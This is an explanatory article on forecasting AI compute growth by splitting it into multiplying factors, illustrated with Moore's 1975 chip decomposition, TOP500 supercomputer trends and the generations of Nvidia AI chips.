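# How hardware trends multiply in forecasts of AI compute growth

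## What do AI compute forecasts measure, and why do growth rates multiply?

Compute is the calculating work that chips do to build and run AI models. Developers build a model by training it, which means using specialised chips to process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, so forecasts of future AI often begin with a forecast of compute. The usual method, called decomposition, is to write total compute as a product of factors, such as the number of chips and the speed of each chip, then project each factor separately and multiply the results. Many of the measurements used in these forecasts come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres.

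### Units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures its speed.

Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its model database, counts that instruction as two FLOP, which matches the way chipmakers report speed. It counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, regardless of number format, which is how many bits a chip uses for each number. Peak speed usually rises in proportion as the bits fall, so a developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can roughly double the FLOP/s of the same chip. A forecaster therefore has to hold the format fixed or treat the change of format as one of the sources of growth.

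To add up different chips, forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that the industry used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. By this measure, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, and one of Nvidia's older A100s counts as a little under a third of an H100. The conversion is based on the chips' specifications, and their real performance can differ.

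### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

The term "AI compute" covers several different quantities, so estimates of 2.5x and 5x growth a year can both be right.

The speed of a single chip grows slowest. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts the growth at 36% a year for 16-bit operations.

The speed of the largest cluster grows much faster than that of a single chip, because builders also put more chips in one place. A cluster is a set of AI chips at one site, connected so that they can work on one job. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an April 2025 survey of more than 500 systems, reports that the leading ones had more than 100,000 chips. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of growth rates, is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The capacity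 of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's table names three companies as users of Colossus 2, so a site's total capacity is only an upper limit on what one job there can use.

Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. The largest training run recorded in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models (the largest of their time) has grown about 5x a year since 2020. The rate depends on which models one counts, and Epoch AI finds 4.4x a year across a broader set of models since 2010. The difference between these rates compounds, so over five years training compute would grow about 3,100x at 5x a year and about 1,650x at 4.4x a year.

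The installed stock is all the computing capacity in existence, but estimates of its size depend on whether they count all chips sold or only those running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amount to about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to go from delivery to use, and about 12 million if they take two. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the operating total. Its compute grew around 4x in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. A developer's compute can keep growing faster than the world's stock as long as the developer can increase its share of that stock.

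Quarterly sales are the computing power that chipmakers add in one quarter. Epoch AI finds that they have grown about 2.5x per year since 2024.

### From chips to training compute

One identity connects the speed of a chip to the training compute of a model:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that a real job achieves. Epoch AI uses it to estimate the training compute of iGPT-L, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for roughly 2,500 V100-days. A V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for one day, so 250 chips running for ten days and 50 chips running for fifty days both count as 2,500 V100-days. The V100's peak speed is 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 0.3. Multiplying these three numbers by 2,500 V100-days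 gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Utilisation is only 0.3 partly because processors have sped up faster than the memory that feeds them, so they spend some of their time waiting for data. In a cluster they also wait for one another across the network, and some calculations do not divide neatly enough to occupy every part of a chip. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that worked hard on the problem and reached 43% to 52%, and a Google system that reportedly reached 62%. Engineers can still improve on such figures, but utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a developer at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5.

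The same total can also be calculated without hardware figures, by counting the operations that the model requires. For a standard language model, the count is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of training examples, with each repeat of an example counted again. For each parameter, the chips perform two operations when the model processes an example and about four more to work out how to correct the model. Epoch AI prefers this method for past models when it has the details, because the method doesn't require a guess about utilisation. Hardware forecasters need the first identity because its factors are the ones chipmakers, builders and engineers change from year to year.

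### Why growth factors multiply

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and the run achieves 40% of it. Multiplying these together gives a training compute of about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A year later the developer has 20,000 chips, each 1.5 times as fast, and trains for 120 days at the same utilisation. Training compute is now about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 3.6 times as much.

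A growth factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied in one year. Here the factors are 2 for chips, 1.5 for speed and 1.2 for duration, so compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6. The starting values cancel, so this factor would be the same for a developer a hundred times larger.

Growth of 100% in the number of chips, 50% in their speed and 20% in the days they run multiplies total compute by 2 × 1.5 × 1.2, or 3.6. Adding the percentages gives 170%, or only 2.7x, because the sum leaves out the effect of each gain on the others. The 10,000 new chips are also faster than last year's (worth 0.5 of the original total), and they also run for the extra days (0.2). The speed gained on the first 10,000 chips applies during the extra days too (0.1), as does the speed gained on the new ones (another 0.1). Those four terms add up to the missing 0.9.

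Adding growth rates instead of multiplying them makes little difference when the rates are small. For example, 3% and 2% compound to 5.06%, against a sum of 5%. At the rates common in AI hardware, the error is large and grows each year. After three years, growth of 3.6x a year gives about 47x, while 2.7x a year gives about 20x.

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, because the logarithm of 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 is log 2 + log 1.5 + log 1.2. A factor's contribution share is the logarithm of its growth divided by that sum. In the example, the shares are about 54% for the number of chips, 32% for speed and 14% for duration. Epoch AI applies the same formula to real frontier training runs, where the number of chips also has the largest share.

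Each share measures how much of the pace of growth comes from one factor, on a scale where equal steps are equal multiplications. New chips account for 54%. Without them, compute would grow 1.8x a year instead of 3.6x, and would take about 14 months to double instead of six and a half. The 54% does not mean that compute would grow by 46% a year without new chips, or that its yearly multiple would be 46% as large.

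Growth in the number of chips multiplies with growth in the speed of each chip. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of the chips it shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Dividing 2 by 1.65 gives 1.21, so the average chip was about 21% faster. By contribution share, roughly 72% of the increase came from more chips and 28% from faster ones.

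### Converting between growth rates

Forecasters state the same growth in three ways. Besides the yearly growth factor, there is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at a constant growth factor, and there are orders of magnitude per year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. For a yearly growth factor g:

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 / log g

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ g

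Going the other way, a doubling time of m months means a yearly factor of 2 raised to the power 12/m.

| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip, 16-bit | 1.36x | 27 months | 0.13 |
| Quarterly sales since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months | 0.40 |
| Installed stock in 2025 | 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| Largest data centre since August 2024 | 3.3x | 7 months | 0.52 |
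| The worked example | 3.6x | 6.5 months | 0.56 |
| Frontier training compute since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 |

Orders of magnitude are the most convenient unit for long periods because they can be added from year to year. Frontier training compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, or four orders of magnitude. At 0.7 orders of magnitude per year, that growth takes a little under six years.

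Two mistakes are common when converting growth rates. The first is reading a growth factor of 2.5x as a 250% increase, when it is a 150% increase. The second is failing to raise a quarterly factor to the fourth power to get a yearly one. Broadcom's doubling in one quarter would be 16x a year if it continued, so a single quarter is a poor basis for extrapolation.

### Why stock and sales grow at different rates

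The stock at the end of a year is the previous stock, plus the year's sales, minus the chips that owners retire. Leaving retirements aside, the stock's growth factor is

1 + (this year's sales / last year's stock)

If sales have grown by the same factor g each year for a long time, the stock also grows by g each year. If the latest year's sales are S, sales were S/g the year before and S/g² the year before that, and the whole series adds up to S × g/(g − 1). The stock is therefore a fixed multiple of yearly sales. At 2.5x a year, the latest year accounts for 60% of the stock and the latest two years for 84%. Because old chips are such a small part of the stock, Epoch AI can leave retirements out of its totals without changing them much.

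When sales growth changes, the stock's growth rate takes time to catch up. Suppose sales had long grown 6x a year and then growth slowed abruptly to 2.5x. The stock would grow by 3.1x in the first year, 2.7x in the second and 2.6x in the third before settling near 2.5x, because it starts out small relative to the new sales. If sales growth sped up instead, the stock would at first grow more slowly than sales.

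Nvidia has been through both phases, with its quarterly sales of computing power growing faster than its cumulative sales at first and more slowly later. In the last quarter of 2023, quarterly sales were 5.8 times those of a year earlier, while cumulative sales since the start of 2022 were 5.1 times as large, based on sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. In the third quarter of 2024, quarterly sales were 2.4 times those of a year earlier and cumulative sales 3.8 times. These sums leave out chips sold before 2022. Including them would lower both cumulative growth figures, but it would undo the reversal only if those chips had nearly as much computing power as everything Nvidia sold from the start of 2022 until September 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute grew 2.7x.

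The stock keeps growing even when sales stay flat. If sales stopped growing after the 2.5x pattern, they would add 60% to the stock in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third. A forecaster who confuses the growth rate of sales with that of the stock can therefore be wrong for several years, even if every measurement is sound.

### Split, project, recombine

To make a decomposition forecast, a forecaster splits the total into factors whose product is that total, projects each factor over the forecast period, and multiplies the projections. The choice of factors depends on what the forecast is for. When Epoch AI projected how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP, its separate inputs included price-performance (FLOP/s per dollar of hardware), the duration of training runs and how developers divide compute among their models.

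Forecasters could instead extend a straight line through past compute totals on a logarithmic chart, and the two methods would agree if every factor kept growing at its past rate. Forecasting each factor separately is useful partly because some factors, such as utilisation and training time, have known limits that a line through past totals does not account for. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and argues that runs beyond about nine months make poor economic sense, because a developer who waited could start with better chips and algorithms. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. In the worked example, if runs stopped getting longer, yearly growth would fall from 3.6x to 3x, and three years' growth from about 47x to 27x, unless the developer made up the difference with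 more chips.

The other reason is that forecasters can measure some factors earlier than the total. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI already lists Meta's Hyperion site at 3.7 million H100-equivalents for January 2028. Chipmakers report revenue every quarter. But forecasters can estimate training compute only once a model exists, and often not even then. Epoch AI, for example, has only limited data on the training runs of closed frontier models since early 2025.

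## How well did the first decompositions of hardware progress predict?

Forecasters decomposed hardware trends long before anyone applied the method to AI, and two early cases are old enough to compare with what happened. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, split the growth in the number of components on a chip into factors. He correctly predicted that one factor would run out, but got the timing wrong. Thirty years later the editors of the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, split the growth in supercomputer speed into factors too. They assumed that past growth would continue, but one of their factors stalled three years after that.

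### Moore's straight line

Moore's first forecast, in 1965, extended a single trend without splitting it into factors. *Electronics* magazine had asked him to predict the next ten years of the semiconductor industry. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, explains that he started from cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until the chip becomes so complex that most copies fail. As manufacturing improves, the number of components that gives the lowest cost per component rises, and the most complex chips on sale stay close to that number. Moore plotted those chips from a single transistor in 1959 to a circuit of about 60 components in 1965. The number had doubled every year, and he extended the line to about 64,000 components in 1975. The most complex chip on sale that year had about 32,000, so his forecast was too high by a factor of two, over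 a decade in which the number rose about 500x.

Other forecasts of the time fared worse when multiplied together. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls a 1964 conference at which one executive predicted that the industry would produce 750 million logic gates (the basic circuits of a computer) a year. Another expected 250,000 gates on a single wafer, the silicon disc that is cut into chips, and a third expected a finished wafer to cost $10. If all three were right, the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year and would spend $30,000 making them. Only multiplying the forecasts together showed that they could not all be true. Moore had thought the demand forecast the most perceptive and the 250,000 gates ridiculous, but the demand forecast turned out to be far too low and the industry did reach 250,000 gates on a wafer.

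### Three factors

Ten years after his first forecast, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the yearly doubling of components per chip into parts to see how long it could continue. Doubling every year from 1959 to 1975 gives a rise of about 65,000x, and he could measure two of its causes. The largest chips had grown about 20x in area. Makers had also narrowed the lines they drew on the silicon, from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. A component drawn with lines a fifth as wide needs a twenty-fifth of the area, and the trend Moore fitted to the whole period gave a density gain of about 32x.

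Area and finer lines together account for 20 × 32 = 640x. Moore credited the rest, about 100x, to "circuit and device cleverness", by which he meant that designers had found ways to waste less of the chip's surface. His totals imply these yearly growth factors and contribution shares:

| Factor | Growth, 1959–1975 | Growth factor per year | Contribution share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chip area | 20x | 1.21x | 27% |
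| Finer lines | 32x | 1.24x | 31% |
| Cleverness (the remainder) | about 100x | 1.33x | 42% |
| Components per chip | about 65,000x | 2x | 100% |

Moore then considered whether each factor could keep growing. Larger chips depended on reducing defects, and he knew of no fundamental obstacle to that. He expected no basic problems with shrinking lines until they reached about one micrometre, which left room for at least as much improvement as in the previous fifteen years. But he allowed cleverness at most another 4x, because the most complex chip of 1975 had almost no empty space left to remove. That chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that passes electric charge from one cell to the next, so its cells can lie side by side without a separate contact for each. The limit on cleverness resembles the one on utilisation, since designers cannot use more than 100% of a chip's surface.

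Moore expected that, without gains from cleverness, the number of components would double about every two years by the end of the decade. He got two years by rounding the share of past growth that came from area and finer lines, which was 58% by contribution share. In 1995, Moore recalled it as "more like 60 percent", but said he hadn't trusted the data that far and had settled on half. Losing half of the doublings turns one a year into one every two years. Without rounding, the pace would be faster. Area and finer lines had together given 640x growth in 16 years, which is 9.3 doublings, or one every 1.7 years, and equals growth of 1.5x a year.

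The cleverness factor is the least certain number in the calculation because it is a remainder, so any error in the total changes it. Yearly doubling implies 65,000 components, but the 1975 chip had only about 32,000. Dividing 32,000 by 640 leaves 50x for cleverness instead of 100x. This change doesn't affect the 1.7-year figure, which depends only on the two factors that Moore had measured, or his argument that cleverness would run out, which he based on the layout of an actual chip. If he had left the remainder unexplained, he would have had no reason to expect a slowdown.

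### What happened after 1975

The growth rate changed at once. Moore had allowed about five more years of yearly doubling because he knew which products Intel was preparing, and in 2006 he wrote, "I knew too much." A CCD memory with four times the capacity of the 1975 chip was almost ready, and engineers were working on one with sixteen times the capacity. The 4x that he still allowed for cleverness would also have lasted just under five years at its earlier pace. But Intel never sold the new memories, because alpha particles from the packaging material could wipe out stored bits and CCDs were especially sensitive to them.

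The table compares Moore's forecast with two simpler ones he could have made from the same data. It shows growth in the number of components per chip since 1975.

| Forecast | By 1980 | By 1985 | By 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's: doubling every year until 1980, then every two years | 32x | 180x | 5,800x |
| Doubling every two years from 1975 | 5.7x | 32x | 1,000x |
| Area and finer lines at their past rates | 7.5x | 57x | 3,200x |

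In his 1995 review, Moore concluded that the product of area and finer lines came very close to the real trend, and that he should have used that product as his forecast in 1975. In his 2006 account, he was less critical of the two-year figure and wrote only that he should have started it sooner.

The chips of the mid-1990s favour the 1995 verdict. Moore expected 64-megabit memories to go on sale in 1995 or 1996. If we count two components per bit, as he did for the CCD, such a chip has 4,096 times as many components as the 1975 device, so the count doubled about every 1.7 years. If we count only one transistor per bit in the later chip, the doubling time rises to 1.8 or 1.9 years, so the comparison depends partly on the counting method.

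Moore's published forecast was also fairly close by 1995, although in 1980 it was about four times higher than the product of area and finer lines. He had predicted a later and sharper slowdown than the one that occurred. Over twenty years these two errors largely cancelled, so anyone checking only the final value would have missed both.

Moore had accurate inside information about what Intel was developing, but he treated those chips as if they were already on sale. Forecasters who count AI data centres still under construction risk making the same mistake.

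Lines kept getting finer at almost exactly the same rate for 35 years, and chip area grew only slightly more slowly than before. Another extrapolation in the 1975 paper failed badly. Moore wrote that wafers were growing about as fast as chips and would continue to grow. A colleague later pointed out that this would have meant a 57-inch wafer by 2000. The largest wafers in use in 2006 were 300 millimetres (about 12 inches) across.

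Line widths kept shrinking on trend partly because companies were aiming to keep pace with it. They had noticed that a new generation of manufacturing doubled density about every three years, and according to Moore, they then moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of their competitors. This raised annual density growth from about 1.26x to 1.41x. A forecaster who looked only for physical limits would have missed this acceleration.

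By 1995 Moore thought that money would limit progress at least as much as physics. A typical piece of manufacturing equipment had cost about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968, and he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. The industry's sales could not grow fast enough to cover such costs for long. Sales had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and if the trend had continued, they would have reached 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025.

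### Splitting the growth of supercomputers

Budgets did eventually slow the growth of supercomputers. Since 1993, the TOP500 has ranked the 500 fastest systems twice a year by their measured speed on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large set of linear equations. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, so builders cannot improve their rank by using a shorter number format.

Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues (2005), in *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing*, split the growth of the list's total speed into two factors. The number of processors had grown 1.29x a year and their average speed 1.40x, for a combined 1.8x. More processors accounted for 43% of the growth and faster ones for 57%. They compared these rates with Moore's law, which they took to mean that processor speed doubles every 18 months, or grows 1.58x a year. Individual processors had improved more slowly than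 that, but the list's total speed had grown faster because buyers were also putting more processors into each system.

The speed factor in this split is also partly a remainder, because the editors calculated it by dividing total speed by the number of processors. It therefore reflects changes in the kinds of processor people bought. The editors suspected that buyers had replaced powerful vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, with less powerful standard ones. That would lower the average speed per processor even if every type improved at the usual rate.

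The editors made their forecast by extending the past growth in speed, rather than projecting the two factors separately. They expected the first system to reach one petaflop/s (10^15 FLOP/s) in about 2009, and speculated that the first system above 100 petaflop/s would arrive around 2015 or shortly after. The first forecast was slightly too cautious, since a system had passed one petaflop/s by November 2008. But the fastest system in 2015 reached only 33.9 petaflop/s.

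Growth on the TOP500 list had slowed by the time Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) repeated the split in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*. They included only new systems without vector processors or accelerators (chips that take over the heaviest calculations). The table shows yearly growth.

| | Until 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors per system | 1.29x | 1.07x |
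| Speed per processor | 1.45x | 1.45x |
| Product of the two | 1.87x | 1.55x |
| Measured growth of the slowest system on the list | 1.91x | 1.55x |

Over eleven years, the old rate compounds to growth of more than 1,000x and the new one to a little over 100x. In this breakdown, the whole slowdown came from slower growth in the number of processors. Their speed kept growing at the same rate, even though chipmakers had completely changed how they achieved it.

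### Why clock speeds stalled

For decades, chipmakers made processors faster mainly by raising the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (Hennessy, 2019) lists the sources of forty years of progress. Processors came to handle wider numbers (about 4x) and more instructions at once (10x to 20x). Chips gained more cores, or separate processing units (32x). Clock speeds rose about 1,300x, from 3 million to 4 billion steps per second, which was about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

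Until the early 2000s chipmakers could raise clock speeds without using more power, thanks to a rule known as Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance measures how much charge the transistor needs at a given voltage. Suppose a chipmaker makes every dimension 1.4 times smaller, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance and voltage both fall by a factor of 1.4, and the energy for each switch falls by 1.4³, or about 2.8x. Twice as many transistors use up 2x of that saving. The remaining 1.4x allows a clock 1.4 times as fast, and the chip as a whole uses the same power as before.

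This worked only as long as the voltage kept falling. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) gives two reasons why it couldn't. A transistor needs a threshold voltage to switch on, and it leaks some current even when off. Neither the threshold nor the leakage shrinks in proportion to the transistor, and lowering the threshold makes the leakage worse. Chipmakers therefore reduced the voltage by less than Dennard's rule required, and their chips ran hotter. Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014).

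Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* estimates that each new generation of chips used to do roughly 2.8 times as much switching as the one before for the same energy, but that more recent generations do only about twice as much. Doubling the number of transistors uses up that entire twofold gain, leaving none for a faster clock.

Chipmakers put the extra transistors into additional cores instead. On the TOP500, the speed of each core stagnated in the late 2000s while the number of cores per processor rose, and together these trends kept processor speed growing at 1.45x a year. A forecast based on clock speed would have predicted a collapse that never appeared in the benchmark results. The change was still a loss for many ordinary programs, because software benefits from additional cores only if it divides its work between them.

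### Why buyers stopped adding processors

The growth in the number of processors had depended on systems using increasing amounts of power. A computer's speed is its energy efficiency multiplied by its power use. Johnsson (2013) compared energy efficiency, which had been doubling about every 19 months, with the speed of TOP500 systems, which had been doubling every 13 or 14 months. The difference implies that the systems' power use was growing by about 20% a year, or roughly 6x per decade.

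Few owners could keep that up. Feldman (2017) notes in *TOP500 Meanderings* that the highest power use on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 in 2017. Money spent on electricity can't be spent on hardware. Once a computer uses all the power its building can supply, the owner has to put up a bigger building or wait for more efficient chips.

After 2009, the speed of the most powerful supercomputers grew at roughly the same pace as their energy efficiency. Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* finds that their speed doubled about every year from 2002 to 2009. Over the next ten years, it doubled only every 2.3 years, while their efficiency doubled every 2.1 years. On these figures, higher power consumption contributed almost nothing to the growth of the leading systems as a group, though a few machines used far more power than any before them.

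The slowest system on the list fell below its old trend in 2008, but the total speed of all 500 stayed on trend until 2013. Some observers first blamed the slowdown on the recession, but growth did not recover when the economy did. The Next Platform (2019) reports a different explanation from Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's editors. The systems near the bottom belong mostly to companies, which bought less when new processors improved less than expected. National laboratories, whose systems dominate the total, had stable budgets and could save for an extra year or two to buy a larger system. This kept the total growing until they could not postpone purchases any longer.

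Strohmaier traced all of this to the end of Dennard scaling. His own 2015 figures seem to conflict with that explanation, since they show no slowdown in speed per processor. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that processors kept getting faster, but each one still needed about as much power as the last, so adding more of them became harder to afford. The sources do not measure how much of the slowdown came from power and how much from hardware prices.

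A forecaster in 2008 who had correctly predicted the speed of each processor would still have overestimated the list's growth. Processor speed and the number of processors had seemed independent while buyers could afford more of both. When power and money ran short, they limited the number of processors, although the underlying problem was in the chips.

### Scoring the 2015 forecast

In 2015 Strohmaier and colleagues expected the largest systems to become about 100 times as fast over the following decade, instead of the 1,000 times the older trend implied. They added that growth would slow further if the processors themselves improved more slowly.

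Even 100x proved too optimistic. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), the fastest system on the November 2026 list, China's LineShine, reaches 2,198 petaflop/s. That is 65 times the speed of the 2015 leader, while the slowest system on the list is about 17 times as fast as its 2015 counterpart. Over a little more than eleven years, these increases amount to growth of about 1.44x and 1.28x a year.

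Part of the recent shortfall comes from a change in who buys the hardware. Only 27 new systems entered the November 2026 TOP500 list, the fewest in its history. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the list's organisers blame competition from AI data centres for memory and other components, and do not think the technology itself has slowed. A forecaster who used the TOP500 as a guide to all computing would have missed most of the growth in AI hardware, because AI companies could afford to keep adding chips after the supercomputing centres slowed down. LineShine uses 42 megawatts, while the largest AI data centres under construction will use a gigawatt or more.

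## What makes each new AI chip faster?

AI companies have kept adding chips, and each new chip has also been much faster than the last, although clock speeds stalled twenty years ago. A chip's peak speed is the product of four factors:

peak FLOP/s = silicon area × transistors per unit of area × operations per transistor per clock cycle × clock rate

Chipmakers have raised the third factor by building units that only multiply matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of the computation in AI, and by using shorter number formats, which need fewer transistors per operation.

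### Five generations of Nvidia chips

The table below lists Nvidia's main AI chips from the V100 to Rubin, which is now in full production. A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the process is the technology that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses to manufacture the chips. The silicon figures up to Blackwell come from *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, a presentation by Nvidia staff (Tirumala and Wong, 2024). Rubin's process and approximate die size come from HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, and its transistor count comes from Nvidia's description of the architecture.

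The speeds of the three oldest chips come from *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, and those of Blackwell and Rubin come from Nvidia's published specifications. All are dense speeds, meaning that the chip performs every multiplication, even those by zero. Dally's figure for the A100 counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, so the table halves it. The 16-bit figures for the A100 and Blackwell are half their 8-bit speeds.

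| | V100 | A100 | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| TSMC process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 4N | 4NP | 3 nm |
| Dies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total die area, mm² | 815 | 826 | 814 | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Transistors, billions | 21 | 54 | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Transistors per mm², millions | 26 | 65 | 98 | 130 | 210 |
| 16-bit speed, petaflop/s | 0.125 | 0.31 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
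| 8-bit speed, petaflop/s | – | 0.62 (integers) | 2 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit floating-point speed, petaflop/s | – | – | – | 10 | 35 |
| 16-bit speed per mm², teraflop/s | 0.15 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

A dash means that the chip's matrix units do not work in that format. A teraflop/s is a thousandth of a petaflop/s.

At 16 bits, Rubin is 32 times as fast as the V100, a growth rate of 1.47x a year. It has twice the silicon area and eight times as many transistors per square millimetre, and each transistor contributes twice as much speed. Density has a contribution share of about 60%, while area and speed per transistor have about 20% each. Speed per transistor has a small share because the V100 already had matrix units and both chips are compared in the same number format.

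### Density

Transistor density rises when a chipmaker makes transistors smaller and packs the wires between them more tightly. An eightfold rise in nine years is a doubling every three years, or 1.26x a year. Chipmakers kept the same pace before they moved to the two-year cycle Moore described.

Chip features have shrunk less than the process names suggest. Going from 12 to 3 nanometres fit eight times as many transistors into the same area, but if every line were a quarter as wide, the gain would have been 16-fold. Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, calls the numbers "a little bit made up". Between 2012 and 2024, the numbers in the names of Nvidia's processes fell from 28 to 4, a factor of seven, while the spacing of the wires shrank by a factor of slightly less than three.

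Since the end of Dennard scaling, heat has limited how much designers can do with the extra transistors. Dally estimates that the newer processes gave only about 3x as much work per watt over those twelve years. Chips have therefore drawn more power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and the rated power of each year's fastest one rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025.

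### Area

A chipmaker can also get more transistors by using more silicon, but large dies are more likely to contain a defect. The fraction of dies that work is called the yield. If defects fall on the wafer at random and a single one ruins a die, then

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

Suppose silicon has an average of one defect per 1,000 mm². An 800 mm² die then has a 45% chance of working, and a 1,600 mm² die has a 20% chance. The maker would use about 7,900 mm² of silicon for each large die that works. Two working dies of half the size would take about 3,600 mm², because the maker can test them separately and throw away only the bad ones. In practice, makers also save many faulty dies by switching off the damaged part.

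Die size also has a hard limit. A lithography machine prints a chip by shining light through a patterned plate, called a reticle, onto one small field of the wafer at a time. The field on current machines measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 mm². Nvidia's dies were already close to this limit in 2017 and have not grown since.

Nvidia got around the limit on die size with Blackwell by putting two dies of nearly the maximum size into one package. It had sold products with two dies as early as 2012, but the link between the dies was slow. Blackwell's dies exchange 10 terabytes a second, more than the 8 terabytes a second that the package can read from its memory, so software can treat them as one processor. Each die is still as large as possible because, according to Tirumala and Wong, signals that stay on one die travel faster and use less energy, and there is room for more connections.

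Packaging raises speed in steps, as dies are added. Rubin has two dies, like Blackwell, so none of its gain over Blackwell came from added area. Nvidia had also planned a four-die package, but HWCooling mentions unconfirmed reports that the company cancelled it because of technical problems.

A package with twice the silicon is faster but also costs more to make and uses more power. TechInsights' *Blackwell Sets New AI Performance Bar* suggests, based on its two dies, that Blackwell might cost twice as much as its predecessor. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts and Blackwell at up to 1,200. Dividing speed by silicon area removes the effect of the bigger package. By this measure, Blackwell is only about 1.3 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, compared with 2.5 times per chip.

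Each Blackwell package contains two dies and each H100 has one, so a factory that processes a fixed number of wafers can make only about half as many Blackwell packages as H100s. A forecaster who multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each will count the same silicon twice if they project the number from years when chips had one die and the speed from years when they had two.

### Clock rate

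AI chips run at much lower clock rates than the fastest general-purpose processors. Nvidia does not list a clock rate for Blackwell Ultra, a later version of Blackwell, but its other specifications are enough to estimate one. The full chip has 160 processing blocks, and each can do 16,384 8-bit operations per cycle. To reach 5 petaflop/s, the blocks must run at about 1.9 billion cycles a second.

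A higher clock rate usually requires a higher voltage, and both increase power use. Nvidia rates Blackwell Ultra at 15 petaflop/s for 4-bit numbers with a power limit of 1,400 watts. Del Sozzo and colleagues list a version for standard servers that uses about 1,100 watts and reaches 14 petaflop/s. The faster version uses 27% more power for 7% more speed. AI calculations divide well among many units, so designers usually get more performance from limited power by adding units than by raising their clock rate.

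### Matrix units

Before a processor does any arithmetic, it uses energy to fetch each instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction on an older manufacturing process. A 16-bit multiplication and addition together use only 1.5 picojoules, so 95% of the energy goes into preparation.

Nvidia's Tensor Cores, the matrix units it introduced with the V100, do much more work per instruction. One instruction multiplies two four-by-four grids of numbers and adds the result to a third. Its 64 multiplications and 64 additions use 110 picojoules, and the overhead is still 30. The energy for each multiplication and addition pair falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2, a 14-fold improvement.

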